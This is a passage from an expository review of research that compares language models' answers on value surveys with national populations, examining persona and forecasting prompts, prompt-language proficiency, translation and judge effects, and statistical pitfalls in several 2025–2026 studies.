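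The comparison doesn't remove differences in capability between models. GPT-3.5, Aya 23 and DeepSeek-V3 did not beat the average distribution for any country, which is what one would expect if they were somewhat inaccurate everywhere. Checking whether a single model falls further short for Egypt than for Germany is more informative.

### Naming the country

The table repeats GPT-5's scores for Germany and China from the opening comparison and adds its scores for three more countries. All prompts were in English. The third column shows GPT-5's scores when it was prompted to answer as a member of the country's population.

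| Country | No country named | Country named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 0.905 | 0.915 | 0.010 |
| Germany | 0.883 | 0.913 | 0.030 |
| Japan | 0.874 | 0.888 | 0.014 |
| China | 0.835 | 0.895 | 0.060 |
| Vietnam | 0.811 | 0.834 | 0.023 |

When the prompt named no country, GPT-5's answers were much closer to Chile's than to China's, with a gap of 0.070. Naming each country reduced the gap to 0.020, so ignorance of Chinese opinion can't explain most of the original gap.

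For Vietnam, however, naming the countries in the prompts narrowed GPT-5's gap with Chile only from 0.094 to about 0.08. Liu and colleagues also tried including five real Vietnamese answer distributions in the prompt, but this raised the score only to 0.845. GPT-5 may have much less information about Vietnamese opinion than about Chinese opinion, so limited capability remains a plausible explanation for the Vietnam gap.

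A single prompt can understate what a model knows. Naming China raised the score of Qwen2.5 72B only from 0.827 to 0.832, but adding five real Chinese distributions raised it to 0.860. The examples supplied some new information, but they may also have helped the model use information it already had. Changing the prompt language can also raise scores.

Another problem is that the prompt that names no country asks for percentages based on the model's understanding of "how humans may respond", rather than for the model's own opinions. GPT-5's results show that its picture of people in general is closer to Chileans than to Chinese people, even though it can describe Chinese people much better when asked. They don't show that GPT-5 shares Chilean opinions.

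### Personas, personalization and forecasting

In their July 2026 study, Wedgwood and colleagues also tested a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as if it came from a given country. The table compares this prompt with the two described earlier, which mention the user's country (personalization) or ask for a prediction (forecasting). The first three columns of numbers show how much closer a model's answers were to people's real answers under each prompt than by default in English. The study covered 13 countries and seven languages.

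| Model | Personalization | Persona | Forecasting | Forecasts with a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 92.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 96.3% |

Forecasting worked best for every model except Claude, for which the three prompts worked almost equally well. A persona and a forecast require the same knowledge of the country, yet GPT-5.4 improved more than twice as much with forecasting. A researcher who used only persona prompts would underestimate how well GPT-5.4 can predict a country's answers, and might attribute gaps to a lack of knowledge when they have another cause. Translation alone moved GPT-5.4's answers slightly further from the real ones, so the change of language can't explain its gain from forecasting. Gemini's gain is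 harder to compare with the other models' gains because it refused many questions, especially in Arabic.

Even with forecasting, the models' answers were 0.270 to 0.293 from the real ones on average. Some of that distance would remain even if the models knew the populations' answers exactly, because each model chose one option per question, and a single choice can't match a divided population. If 60% of a country says yes, the best single answer is 0.4 away. The change in distance is therefore a better guide to the models' knowledge than the distance that remains.

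The gains also varied by topic. Forecasting brought GPT-5.4 closer to people's answers by 0.187 on religion and science and by 0.111 on work and the economy. It did much worse on trust in institutions, where it greatly overestimated how far India's trust exceeds the world average and missed China's unusually high trust. So ignorance is a poor explanation for why its default answers differ from other countries' on religion, but a plausible one on institutional trust. An average over all 101 questions would hide this difference.

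Forecasting helped most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, where people's answers differ clearly from the models' defaults. GPT-5.4 gained much less for the United States (0.025), Canada (0.018) and Great Britain (0.010). Qwen's forecasts for these three countries were further from people's real answers than its defaults were. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, familiar contrasts between countries better than small adjustments. When a forecast is worse than the default, the control provides no information about the cause of the gap.

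Building a model for a region did not guarantee better forecasts. Jais-2-8B, a small model built for Arabic, moved 0.022 further from the answers in three Arabic-speaking countries when it made forecasts, while GPT-5.4 moved 0.114 closer.

### Ten commercial models and 50,116 people

Another way to reduce the influence of capability is to test only strong models. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The study used questions from the 2023–2024 European Social Survey rather than the World Values Survey, partly because models have probably seen the World Values Survey's questions and published results during training. Memorised results would also be a problem for the previous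 two studies, because a model could predict a country's answers to those questions without knowing much about the country's opinions on other questions.

The researchers asked each question 20 times in English and kept each model's most common answer. They then scored the model against every person separately:

alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

They averaged this over the questions, then over the people in each group. The table shows some of the resulting gaps, averaged over the ten models.

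| Closer to the models | Further from the models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most comfortable on their household income | People least comfortable | 0.039 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 |

People with more education and higher incomes were also closer to the models. Santurkar and colleagues had found a similar pattern among Americans for OpenAI's early tuned models, so it has persisted in much more capable ones. Wightman and colleagues suggest that some of the gaps come from questions about gender equality and gay rights, on which most models either refuse to answer or support equality, so people with traditional views score lower.

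The models' overall alignment levels ranged from 0.581 (GPT-5.5) to 0.745 (Claude Opus 4.7). This ranking is weak evidence about capability, because a model can score higher by choosing middle options. If people divide evenly between the options on a five-point question, a model that answers 3 is on average 1.2 points from their answers and scores 0.76, while one that answers 1 is on average 2 points away and scores 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large chose middle options especially often, which probably raised their levels.

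When Wightman and colleagues repeatedly resampled the models' answers, the score levels changed noticeably, but the gaps between groups stayed much the same. They also scored a hypothetical model that always chose the midpoint. Its pattern of gaps could not explain the main results, although a preference for middle answers may have contributed to some gaps for individual models.

Testing strong models narrows the differences in capability but doesn't remove them. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77% of questions, while DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%. A gap that all ten models share can't come from differences in capability between them, but it could come from a weakness they have in common, such as knowing less about Bulgaria than about Sweden. Wightman and colleagues did not ask the models to predict each group's answers, so their study can't rule this out.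 This would be simple to add, since the human answers are already available.

### Is it the country or the people who live in it?

Sweden might be closer to the models than Bulgaria just because the two populations differ in education, income or religion. Wightman and colleagues tested this by reweighting the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of people. Each person's weight was:

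weight = survey weight / estimated probability of living in that country, given the person's characteristics

Reweighting gives more weight to people whose characteristics are rare in their own country but common in the whole sample. Suppose graduates make up 20% of a country's respondents and 40% of the whole sample, and that graduates there score 0.68 with a model while everyone else scores 0.62. Reweighting raises the country's average from 0.632 to 0.644.

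Reweighting reduced the differences between countries only slightly. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the countries' average scores fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. The largest proportional fall was about 15%, for Mistral Large, and the smallest was about 1%, for DeepSeek V4. The measured population characteristics therefore explain little of the gap between countries, although the method can adjust only for characteristics that the survey recorded, and it did not fully balance religious denomination.

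The researchers also tried to predict each person's alignment score. Country of residence alone explained from 7.3% of the variation for Mistral Large to 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. For every model, country explained about as much as 15 social characteristics combined, or more. Country and social characteristics together explained 27.8% to 42.8%, so each adds information the other lacks.

For most models, country explained much less of the variation on the 21 questions about personal values, such as whether tradition or success is important. Opinions on subjects such as climate policy and gay rights may depend more on a country's politics and media than personal values do. Nationality could therefore look more important in a study that uses only political questions than in one that asks about personal values.

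### Models outside the human range

These comparisons show which groups a model is closer to, but the model may not be close to any of them. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey. They put each question in 625 situations that varied economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social rank, for a total of about 150,000 queries per model. They converted the answers into scores on ten values, including power, tradition and security, and did the same for about 95,000 survey respondents.

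Each model and each country then had an average position and a spread in this ten-dimensional space. The researchers measured the distance between two of them with a version of the Wasserstein distance that can be split into two parts:

distance² = squared distance between the averages + difference in spread

The two most distant countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even their closest country. About 92% of the squared distance came from differences in average answers, so the models' typical answers differed from people's, and the gap was not just due to the models' answers being less varied.

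Large commercial models tended to differ from people in the same way. Zhang and colleagues divided the survey respondents into five types. Nine of the twelve commercial models they list were closest to a type with high scores for stimulation, power and self-direction, which includes only 10.5% of respondents. Just one of the ten smaller open models listed was closest to that type.

The evidence that large models form a tight cluster is weaker. The commercial models' distances from the average person ranged from 0.536 for Doubao 1.5 to 1.505 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a wider range than among the open models. The open models were closer to the average person overall, at 0.752 compared with 0.984. Greater capability may move models further from the average person. But small models could also seem closer because guessing puts them near the middle of every value scale, where the human average might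 also be. Zhang and colleagues don't report the position of a model that answers at random, which would help distinguish between the two explanations.

The human and model data also differ in ways that could exaggerate the distance. Survey respondents did not see the 625 invented situations given to the models, some of which pushed the models' answers in particular directions. A country's answers also vary because people differ, while a model's answers vary because the situations differ. A narrow spread shows that the model reacts little to circumstances, which is not the same as lacking a population's diversity.

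If most models really are outside the human range, a model may not resemble even its closest group. For example, if countries' scores on one value run from 0.3 to 0.6, a model at 0.7 and a model at 1.2 are both closest to the country at 0.6. Both also have the same alignment gap, 0.3, between that country and the one at 0.3. But the first model is 0.1 from its closest group and the second is 0.6 away. The closest group shows the direction in which both models depart from people, but only the first model resembles that group.

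With several values, knowing which group is closest can be even less informative. If two countries are 0.4 apart and a model is 1.0 from the first, at right angles to the line between them, its distance from the second is √(1.0² + 0.4²) ≈ 1.08. The model is closer to the first country by only 0.08, so a small change in the questions could reverse the order.

Researchers should report how far a model is from its closest group and compare this with the distances between the groups. If a model is further from its closest country than any two countries are from each other, saying that the model has that country's values is misleading.

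How researchers ask the questions may also determine whether a model falls outside the human range. When GPT-5 answered for itself in Zhang and colleagues' study, it was 0.974 from the average person, while the average respondent was 0.527 away. But when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to estimate how people would respond, it matched six countries and regions, including Japan and Argentina, about as well as the average human distribution did. The two studies use different scales, so their distances cannot be compared directly. Still, a model can describe ordinary human opinion fairly well and give unusual answers when it responds for itself.

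## How can weak command of the prompt language look like a difference in values?

The World Values Survey asks people whether casual sex is justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Suppose a model's answers average 8 in English and 6 in Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages. The model may express more conservative values in Amharic, or it may have the same values in both languages but understand Amharic poorly. To tell which is true, researchers need to know the model's prompt-language proficiency, which is how well it understands and writes the language of the question.

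### From the translated question to the recorded answer

Errors can come from the translation of a survey question. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models in 11 languages using the survey's official translations. Where the English item asks about "casual sex", the German version asks about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version asks about sex outside a formal (marital) relationship. Both are more specific than the English, so a model with identical views in all three languages could reasonably give three different answers.

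Answer labels can introduce errors of their own. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022), software translated labels such as "important" as single words, then searched for those translations in the translated sentences. When a translated sentence used a different word, another program had to identify which word was the label.

The model then has to understand the question and the scale. It could miss the negation in "never justifiable", or assume that 1 means strong approval. Guessing the scale's direction from other questions doesn't help. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) points out that the lowest number means agreement on some of the survey's questions and disagreement on others.

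Evidence on negation is mixed. In *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models* (2026), results for models that process images and text differed by up to 27.5 percentage points between languages. But *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that text models translate negation reliably. In six open models, the internal pattern for negation in one language could be used to add or remove negation in another. The main tests covered English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, so they are weak evidence about languages with much less training text.

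A model that is unsure what a question means may choose a middle option. A higher share of neutral answers in Amharic than in English would be better evidence of confusion than neutral answers alone, since the models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* were fairly neutral on most topics.

The model may also give no usable answer. When prompts in the same study requested a human perspective, GPT-4 gave valid replies to 91% of questions in English and 36% in Farsi. As with refusals by tuned models, a fair comparison uses only the questions answered in both languages. But reply rates are a poor measure of proficiency, since GPT-3.5 gave valid replies to all the Hindi questions and only 68% of the English ones.

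Some models replied in English to questions in other languages. This could change the content of their answers, because models draw on different cultural information in different languages, according to *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026).

Poor comprehension can also make answers unstable, although prompt language barely affected consistency in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. Still, consistency doesn't prove comprehension, because a model that always reads the scale backwards would also be consistent.

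Finally, if the model answers in its own words, a second model often scores the text, and this judge may have a weak command of the language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five judge models in 25 languages and found that their verdicts were inconsistent across languages, with an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Consistency was particularly poor in languages with little training text, and using a larger judge did not directly improve it. Even so, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings...* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that many studies rely on a single judge.

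*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used two judges to score the individualism of models' advice in seven languages. The judges' scores correlated at only 0.575. One judge's ratings on three secondary scales were so close to neutral that the paper excluded them. The paper doesn't link this to any language, but a judge that gave near-neutral ratings only in Amharic would make a model's Amharic answers look more moderate than its English ones.

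### How these errors change the closest country

Suppose the researcher groups the ten-point scale into three answers. In English, the model answers "never" 10% of the time, "sometimes" 20% and "always" 70%. In Amharic, it has the same opinion but understands the item in only 50 of 100 attempts.

| What the model does in Amharic | Attempts | Never | Sometimes | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the item | 50 | 5 | 10 | 35 |
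| Reads the scale backwards | 20 | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Chooses the middle | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Guesses | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 24 | 34 | 42 |

The answers' total variation distance from a uniform distribution falls from 0.37 in English to 0.09 in Amharic. The next table compares both sets of answers with the proportions of people in three invented countries who answer "never", "sometimes" and "always".

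| Country | People's answers | Distance in English | Distance in Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 10/30/60 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Divided | 35/35/30 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Strict | 80/15/5 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The country closest to the model changes from the permissive one to the divided one because, as the census experiment showed, near-uniform answers resemble those of a divided population. The model also moves closer to the strict country. If Ethiopians held strict views, a researcher might conclude that Amharic prompts brought out local values, when the model's weak Amharic had only made its answers closer to uniform.

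Something similar may have happened in *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), where researchers asked models how strongly they supported actions that reflect 12 Chinese social values, such as patriotism and integrity. Mistral 7B, which learned mainly from English text, scored 88.1 in English and 63.6 in Chinese. If these scores are percentages of the maximum, random answers would average 50. A model with the same views in both languages would then score 63.6 in Chinese if it guessed 64% of the time, or if it read the scale backwards 32% of the time. Weak proficiency in Chinese is a plausible explanation, because Chinese prompts might be expected to evoke Chinese values, yet this model supported them least in Chinese.

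### Designs that separate language from values

Researchers who ask about Germany in German and Turkey in Turkish change the country and the language together. A crossed design asks about every country in every language:

answer = average + country effect + language effect + effect of matching language and country

Comparing two countries within one language cancels any shift the language causes in the answers for both. But guessing still shrinks the difference between the model's answers for the two countries, as it shrinks the gaps between parties in the German quiz.

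In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked models to predict how people in Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey would rate the appropriateness of everyday behaviour, such as flirting or singing, in various situations. They asked about each country in English and in each of the four countries' languages. With English prompts, GPT-5.4's predictions varied between countries 36% as much as people's ratings did. This rose to 75% when the prompts about each country were in its own language, but averaged about 36% when one of these languages was used for all four countries. The additional variation therefore came from using different languages for different countries. Some of it may reflect better local knowledge, and some may arise because each language raises or lowers the predicted ratings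 for every country.

Researchers can also compare countries that share a language. Eriksson and colleagues' human respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so neither language nor translation can explain a difference between a model's predictions for the two countries. Wedgwood and colleagues selected three countries each for Arabic, English and Spanish, which allows the same comparison. But a model that reads Arabic badly may still miss real differences between Arabic-speaking countries.

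The design should also include a language unrelated to the target country. Jeripity Venkata varied whether a prompt was in English or the user's language and whether it named the user's country. Comparing the Hindi and English prompts that name India isolates the effect of language, but it can't show whether Hindi evokes Indian values or just makes the question harder to understand.

Prompting the model about India in another language it knows about as well as Hindi would help explain why its answers become more moderate in Hindi. If they become more moderate by the same amount in both languages, weak proficiency is the more likely cause. If they change only in Hindi, the language probably evokes something specific to India.

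Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, included many unrelated combinations. Ten models answered a cultural survey as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. The answers for all countries clustered near a global average, which made India look like the best-matched country because Indians' answers are also near that average. The researchers therefore used a ratio:

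deviation ratio = country's distance from the human average / model's distance from the country

A model that always gave the human average would score 1 for every country. The scores were 1.02 for India and 1.99 for the United States, so only the American result is much better than that baseline. Like Liu and colleagues' comparison with the average human distribution, the ratio helps researchers detect accidental matches, including those caused by weak comprehension pulling answers towards the middle.

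Official translations help because models then answer the same wording as people. Rystrøm and colleagues instead translated English prompts into each language, so the prompts are comparable with each other but may not match what survey respondents read. Researchers who use official translations usually still have to translate the added instructions themselves.

Researchers should also test whether the model understands each item by asking factual questions in the same language. For the item on casual sex, they could ask which number means "never justifiable", or whether someone who answers 9 is more accepting than someone who answers 3. Human surveys already use such checks. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) gave respondents in 14 languages a fluency question with one correct answer and an attention check, and excluded about 15% of responses.

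These tests can also support a rough correction. Suppose a model would call casual sex justifiable in a share y of its answers, but reads the scale backwards in a share r of cases:

observed share = y(1 − r) + (1 − y)r

y = (observed share − r) / (1 − 2r)

If the observed share is 62% and r is 0.2 on the comprehension test, then y is 0.42 / 0.6, or 70%. This assumes the model misreads opinion questions as often as factual ones. The correction becomes unreliable as r approaches 0.5, where the answers contain no information about the model's opinion.

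### Scoring proficiency in each language

Researchers can use existing parallel tests, which contain the same questions in many languages, instead of writing their own. Belebele has multiple-choice questions about short passages in more than 100 languages. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) extends the MMLU knowledge test from English to 41 other languages.

A raw score should first be adjusted for guessing. With four options, a model that guesses gets 25%, so its proficiency relative to English is:

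relative proficiency = (score − 25) / (English score − 25)

If a model scores 80% in English, 74% in Turkish and 45% in Amharic, its relative proficiency is 0.89 in Turkish and 0.36 in Amharic. A researcher who required at least 0.80 would compare English with Turkish and leave out Amharic.

The minimum level of language ability should be set separately for each model. *Self-Alignment* (2024) used only languages with at least 10,000 Wikipedia articles, but article counts measure how much text exists, and two models can differ greatly in how well they learned from it. Any minimum also excludes some of the people for whom models may work worst. Libovický cites a finding that GPT-4o's error rate in representing societies' values was five times higher for languages with little online text than for those with a lot. Some of those errors may come from a lack of knowledge about the societies, which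 a language test would not measure.

Proficiency scores can also depend on cultural knowledge. Singh and colleagues had annotators review 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each of 57 subjects. The annotators classed 28% as culturally sensitive, meaning that a correct answer requires cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. One such question is about voting behaviour in the United States. Of the questions tagged with a culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture.

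A model that reads Amharic well could still fail the Amharic version of the voting question because it knows little about American elections, while a model that reads Amharic less well might get it right. Using these scores to control for proficiency would therefore also partly control for knowledge of the United States. General-knowledge tests of capability have the same problem.

Singh and colleagues recommend reporting scores on culturally sensitive and culturally neutral questions separately. They ranked 14 models on each set and compared the results with the ranking on all the annotated questions. The models' positions shifted by a total of 7.3 places on average for the sensitive set and 3.7 for the neutral set. Cultural knowledge may explain part of this difference, but the neutral set makes up 72% of the annotated questions, so its ranking should be closer to the overall one anyway.

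The neutral questions are the better control for language proficiency, but they include a larger share of science, medicine and business questions, so they test technical vocabulary more than the everyday moral language of opinion surveys. Translation quality also varies. Professionals worked on 14 of the languages and volunteers on 11. The other 16 had only machine translation, so a low score in one of them may come from a bad translation. Belebele is a useful second measure because the answers are in its passages, so its questions depend less on outside knowledge.

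### Using English for everyone

Hu and colleagues avoided the problem in SimBench by using the official English version of every question, even when people had answered in other languages. This is sensible for comparing how well models predict populations' answers under the same conditions.

English prompts can still create a mismatch with the human data. A model asked in English to predict Egyptians' views on "casual sex" is given a broader question than the one Egyptians answered in Arabic. It may correctly predict how they would answer the English question and still get a low score. The model may also have learned things from Arabic text that it doesn't use when the prompt is in English. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that prompt language may affect how well models simulate people and encourage further research.

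English-only tests also cannot show how a model answers people who write in other languages. If the model misreads a question in Amharic, that error affects the answer the person receives. Controlling for proficiency helps explain why that answer differs from the English one, but a study of how well the model serves Amharic speakers should count such errors.

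## Does prompt language still matter once proficiency is accounted for?

Prompt language changes the answers of even the strongest models, which suggests that weak proficiency isn't the whole explanation. It is less clear how much of the change would remain if a model knew both languages equally well, because few researchers have included a proficiency score in their analysis. Rystrøm and colleagues included one for nine tuned models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. The models were three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, three sizes of OLMo 2, and three OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

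### Imagined interviews in four languages

The prompts asked the model to imagine a researcher interviewing ten people about a topic such as abortion or income equality, and to summarise their replies, without naming a country. GPT-4.1 mini then labelled each reply as for, against or neither. The model's score on a topic was the share of "for" replies among those labelled for or against, so seven for, one against and two neither gave 7/8, or 0.875. The human equivalent is the share of a population that takes the same side in the World Values Survey or its European counterpart.

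Alignment in this study is the rank correlation between a model's topic scores and a population's. A model that answers at random would therefore score about zero with every population, instead of looking close to the divided ones. Noise still lowers the score, though. Suppose a model's underlying opinions have a correlation of c with Danish opinion, and two sets of its answers on the same topics have a correlation of s with each other. Then:

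observed alignment ≈ c × √s

If c is 0.8, alignment is 0.40 when s is 0.25 and 0.64 when s is 0.64. The model's opinions are the same in both cases, but its answers are steadier in the second.

Rystrøm and colleagues therefore included both self-consistency and capability in their regression:

alignment = model's baseline + (consistency slope × self-consistency) + (capability slope × capability) + error

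The baseline allows for a model that aligns well in every language, and for many scores coming from the same model. Each language has one consistency slope, and each combination of family and language has one capability slope, making twelve capability slopes in total. Capability is the model's performance on benchmarks in the prompt language. The table shows the capability slopes, with an asterisk where p is below 0.05.

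| Family | English | Danish | Dutch | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | positive* | positive* | positive* | positive* |
| OLMo 2 | 0.07 | 0.44* | 0.29* | 0.01 |
| OpenAI | −0.24* | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.30* |

If benchmark scores run from 0 to 1, OLMo's slope in Danish means that a model scoring 10 percentage points higher has an alignment score 0.044 higher. The researchers conclude that better language skills don't reliably bring better alignment. They suggest there may be a threshold below which language skills help and above which other influences, such as the preferences of developers and annotators, matter more.

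The consistency slopes ranged from 0.405 to 0.723, depending on the language. The first version of the paper reported a single slope of 0.62 and described self-consistency as a stronger predictor than language capability. But much of this relationship could be arithmetic. In the example above, alignment rises by 0.24 and self-consistency by 0.39, which gives a slope of 0.62 without any change in opinions. All the models were also less consistent than people, whose resampled survey answers had correlations of 0.66 to 0.84, so noise could have had a large effect on the scores.

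### What the capability slopes measure

The benchmarks differ between languages. In the first version, the English score averages tests of knowledge, reading, school mathematics and programming. The Danish score covers named entities, grammar, question answering and idioms, and the Portuguese score includes the Brazilian bar exam. The idioms and law questions test local knowledge as well as language. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the English average rose from 60% to 88%, largely because mathematics rose from 57% to 90% and programming from 48% to 91%. OpenAI's negative slope in English is therefore not evidence that a better command of English reduces alignment.

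The range of capability also differs between families. On the same benchmarks, the Gemma models' Danish averages range from 30% to 66%, while OpenAI's range only from 67% to 74%. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are less than half a point apart, so OpenAI's slope in Danish depends almost entirely on how GPT-3.5 Turbo compares with those two models. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval for the slope from about −0.11 to 0.22, so the true slope could be moderately positive.

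Another problem is that the published equation has no separate term for language. If all the OpenAI models did worse in Portuguese for some other reason, the capability slope would have to absorb the difference. Take three models with capability scores of 0.72, 0.83 and 0.87, whose alignment in Portuguese is 0.20 below their baselines whatever their capability. A line forced through zero gives:

slope = −0.20 × (0.72 + 0.83 + 0.87) / (0.72² + 0.83² + 0.87²) ≈ −0.25

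That is close to OpenAI's actual slopes in English and Portuguese, even though alignment in this example doesn't fall as capability rises. Adding a term for each combination of language and family would fix the problem, but it would leave only three models for estimating each slope. The baselines also don't allow for a model that does unusually well in one language, so the p-values are probably too small.

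Controlling for self-consistency may also remove part of the benefit of proficiency from the capability slope, because a model that understands Danish better should give steadier answers in Danish. Suppose 10 more points on the benchmarks raise self-consistency by 0.10, and the consistency slope is 0.6. Alignment then rises by 0.06 through steadier answers. If the capability slope is 0.05, the same 10 points add only another 0.005, so someone who reads that slope alone will miss most of the benefit.

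Translation and judging are smaller concerns in the published version. GPT-3.5 translated the prompts, and the researchers checked the translations by hand. They also labelled 200 replies and agreed with GPT-4.1 mini's labels on 91%. If those replies were spread evenly over the four languages, the margin of error for each language is about 8 points. Missing answers may matter more. Of the 300 prompts for each model and language, between 111 and 299 got a usable response. The researchers also left out Llama and Mistral models that didn't follow the instructions or always replied in English, so the remaining models are unusually good at answering in the prompt language.

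### The American lean in each language

The second regression estimates each model's alignment gap between the United States and the countries where the prompt language is native. Random errors multiply both correlations by the same factor, so they shrink the gap without reversing it. For example, if a model's underlying correlations are 0.8 with Denmark and 0.7 with the United States, and s is 0.25, the observed scores are 0.40 and 0.35. Low proficiency is therefore less likely to reverse this result, unless the model systematically misreads some topics.

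The results changed greatly between the two versions of the paper.

| | First version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4.1 mini |
| Highest alignment | about 0.4 | about 0.7 |
| Closer to the US in English | 6 of 6 models | 9 of 9 |
| Closer to the US in Portuguese | 0 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| Closer to the US in Dutch | 5 of 6 | 0 of 9 |
| Closer to the US in Danish | 3 of 6 | 1 of 9 |

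The published version adds the three OLMo models to the original six, so all six of those changed sides in Portuguese. Random judging errors can't explain this, for the reason just given. The cause was probably systematic, such as how each judge scored certain topics or how the researchers decided which survey answers count as support. The published figures deserve more weight because the researchers checked the new judge against their own labels. But the Portuguese result is still weak evidence about the effect of language, because it reversed when the scoring changed.

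Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that models lean less towards the United States in Danish and Dutch because people in one country write most of the text in each of those languages. A simpler explanation is possible, because *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that ten models leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan whatever the prompt. A model with such a lean might be closer to the Dutch than to Americans even when it answers in English. The researchers could test this by scoring the models' English answers against Dutch and American opinion. If the gap is the same as in Dutch, the prompt language did not affect it.

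The English result has a similar problem. The comparison countries include Kenya as well as the United Kingdom, so a general lean towards Western opinion could be mistaken for a lean towards American opinion. In the first version, the Gemma models ended up closest to Canada.

### Prompting in the language of the survey

Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper on global opinion reported a more positive result. They tested eight models on ten countries, in each of which all respondents had answered in a single language. For each country, they compared English with the local language under three kinds of prompt: one that named no country, one that named the country, and one that also gave five of the country's real answer distributions. The local language raised alignment in over 82% of the 240 comparisons.

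The table covers the prompts that named no country. The averages over the ten countries are calculated from the paper's scores, and the gains are calculated from the unrounded averages.

| Model | Gain for China | Average, English | Average, local language | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 35B | 0.007 | 0.830 | 0.833 | 0.003 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.016 | 0.820 | 0.824 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.007 | 0.842 | 0.853 | 0.011 |
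| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.017 | 0.859 | 0.871 | 0.012 |
| GPT-5 | 0.025 | 0.873 | 0.882 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.032 | 0.858 | 0.877 | 0.019 |
| GPT-4 | 0.037 | 0.852 | 0.878 | 0.026 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.052 | 0.840 | 0.877 | 0.037 |

These gains are mostly small. Only 28 of the 80 averaged comparisons show a statistically significant gain, and 17 of those 28 come from GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.

Liu and colleagues did not measure proficiency, but it does not explain the spread in gains well. GPT-5 gained much less than GPT-4, and Aya 23, which its developers built to be multilingual, hardly gained. DeepSeek-V3 comes from a Chinese company but gained almost as much in Japanese (0.051) as in Chinese, while Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gained only 0.017 in Chinese.

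The middle columns suggest a different explanation. In the local languages, the last four models in the table averaged between 0.877 and 0.882. They gained different amounts mainly because their English scores differed, with DeepSeek-V3's the lowest. Proficiency may still explain why Aya 23 and GPT-3.5 scored low in the local languages, but they scored low in English too.

Comparing different-sized models from the same family gives a better test. In the first version of their paper, Rystrøm and colleagues proposed using Qwen2.5 to look for a capability threshold, and Liu and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen2.5. The table shows how alignment changed when prompts were in the local language instead of English.

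| Qwen2.5 model | China, in Chinese | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −0.013 | −0.003 |
| 1.5B | −0.014 | −0.006 |
| 3B | +0.011 | +0.036 |
| 7B | +0.021 | −0.021 |
| 14B | +0.027 | −0.013 |
| 72B | +0.017 | +0.027 |

The Chinese results fit a threshold between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, with little further improvement after 7 billion. The German results don't follow any clear pattern. Model size is only a rough proxy for proficiency, and it also affects the English answers.

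### Why the local language might help

The official translations may explain some of the gain. Liu and colleagues took their questions from the questionnaires that respondents had read in each country. The wording in these can be more specific than in the English version, as the item on casual sex showed, so a model could match people better in the local language simply because it was answering the same question they had answered.

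The prompt's language can also indicate whose answers to estimate. Since the prompt asked about people in general, a model given the Vietnamese version may reasonably estimate the answers of people in Vietnam. Spanish is a weaker cue because people speak it in many countries. When the prompt named no country, the local language raised alignment in 14 of 24 comparisons for Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, and in 50 of 56 for the other seven countries. Liu and colleagues suggest that Spanish prompts may produce an average opinion for the Spanish-speaking world. If so, the gains come from predicting the population implied by the language, and are weaker evidence of the model's own opinions.

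These gains also don't show that the model moved towards one country's opinions in particular. Chinese prompts might raise a model's alignment with Germany as much as with China, for instance by moving its answers towards the worldwide average. Scoring the answers to Chinese prompts against German opinion would show whether they do, without any new queries.

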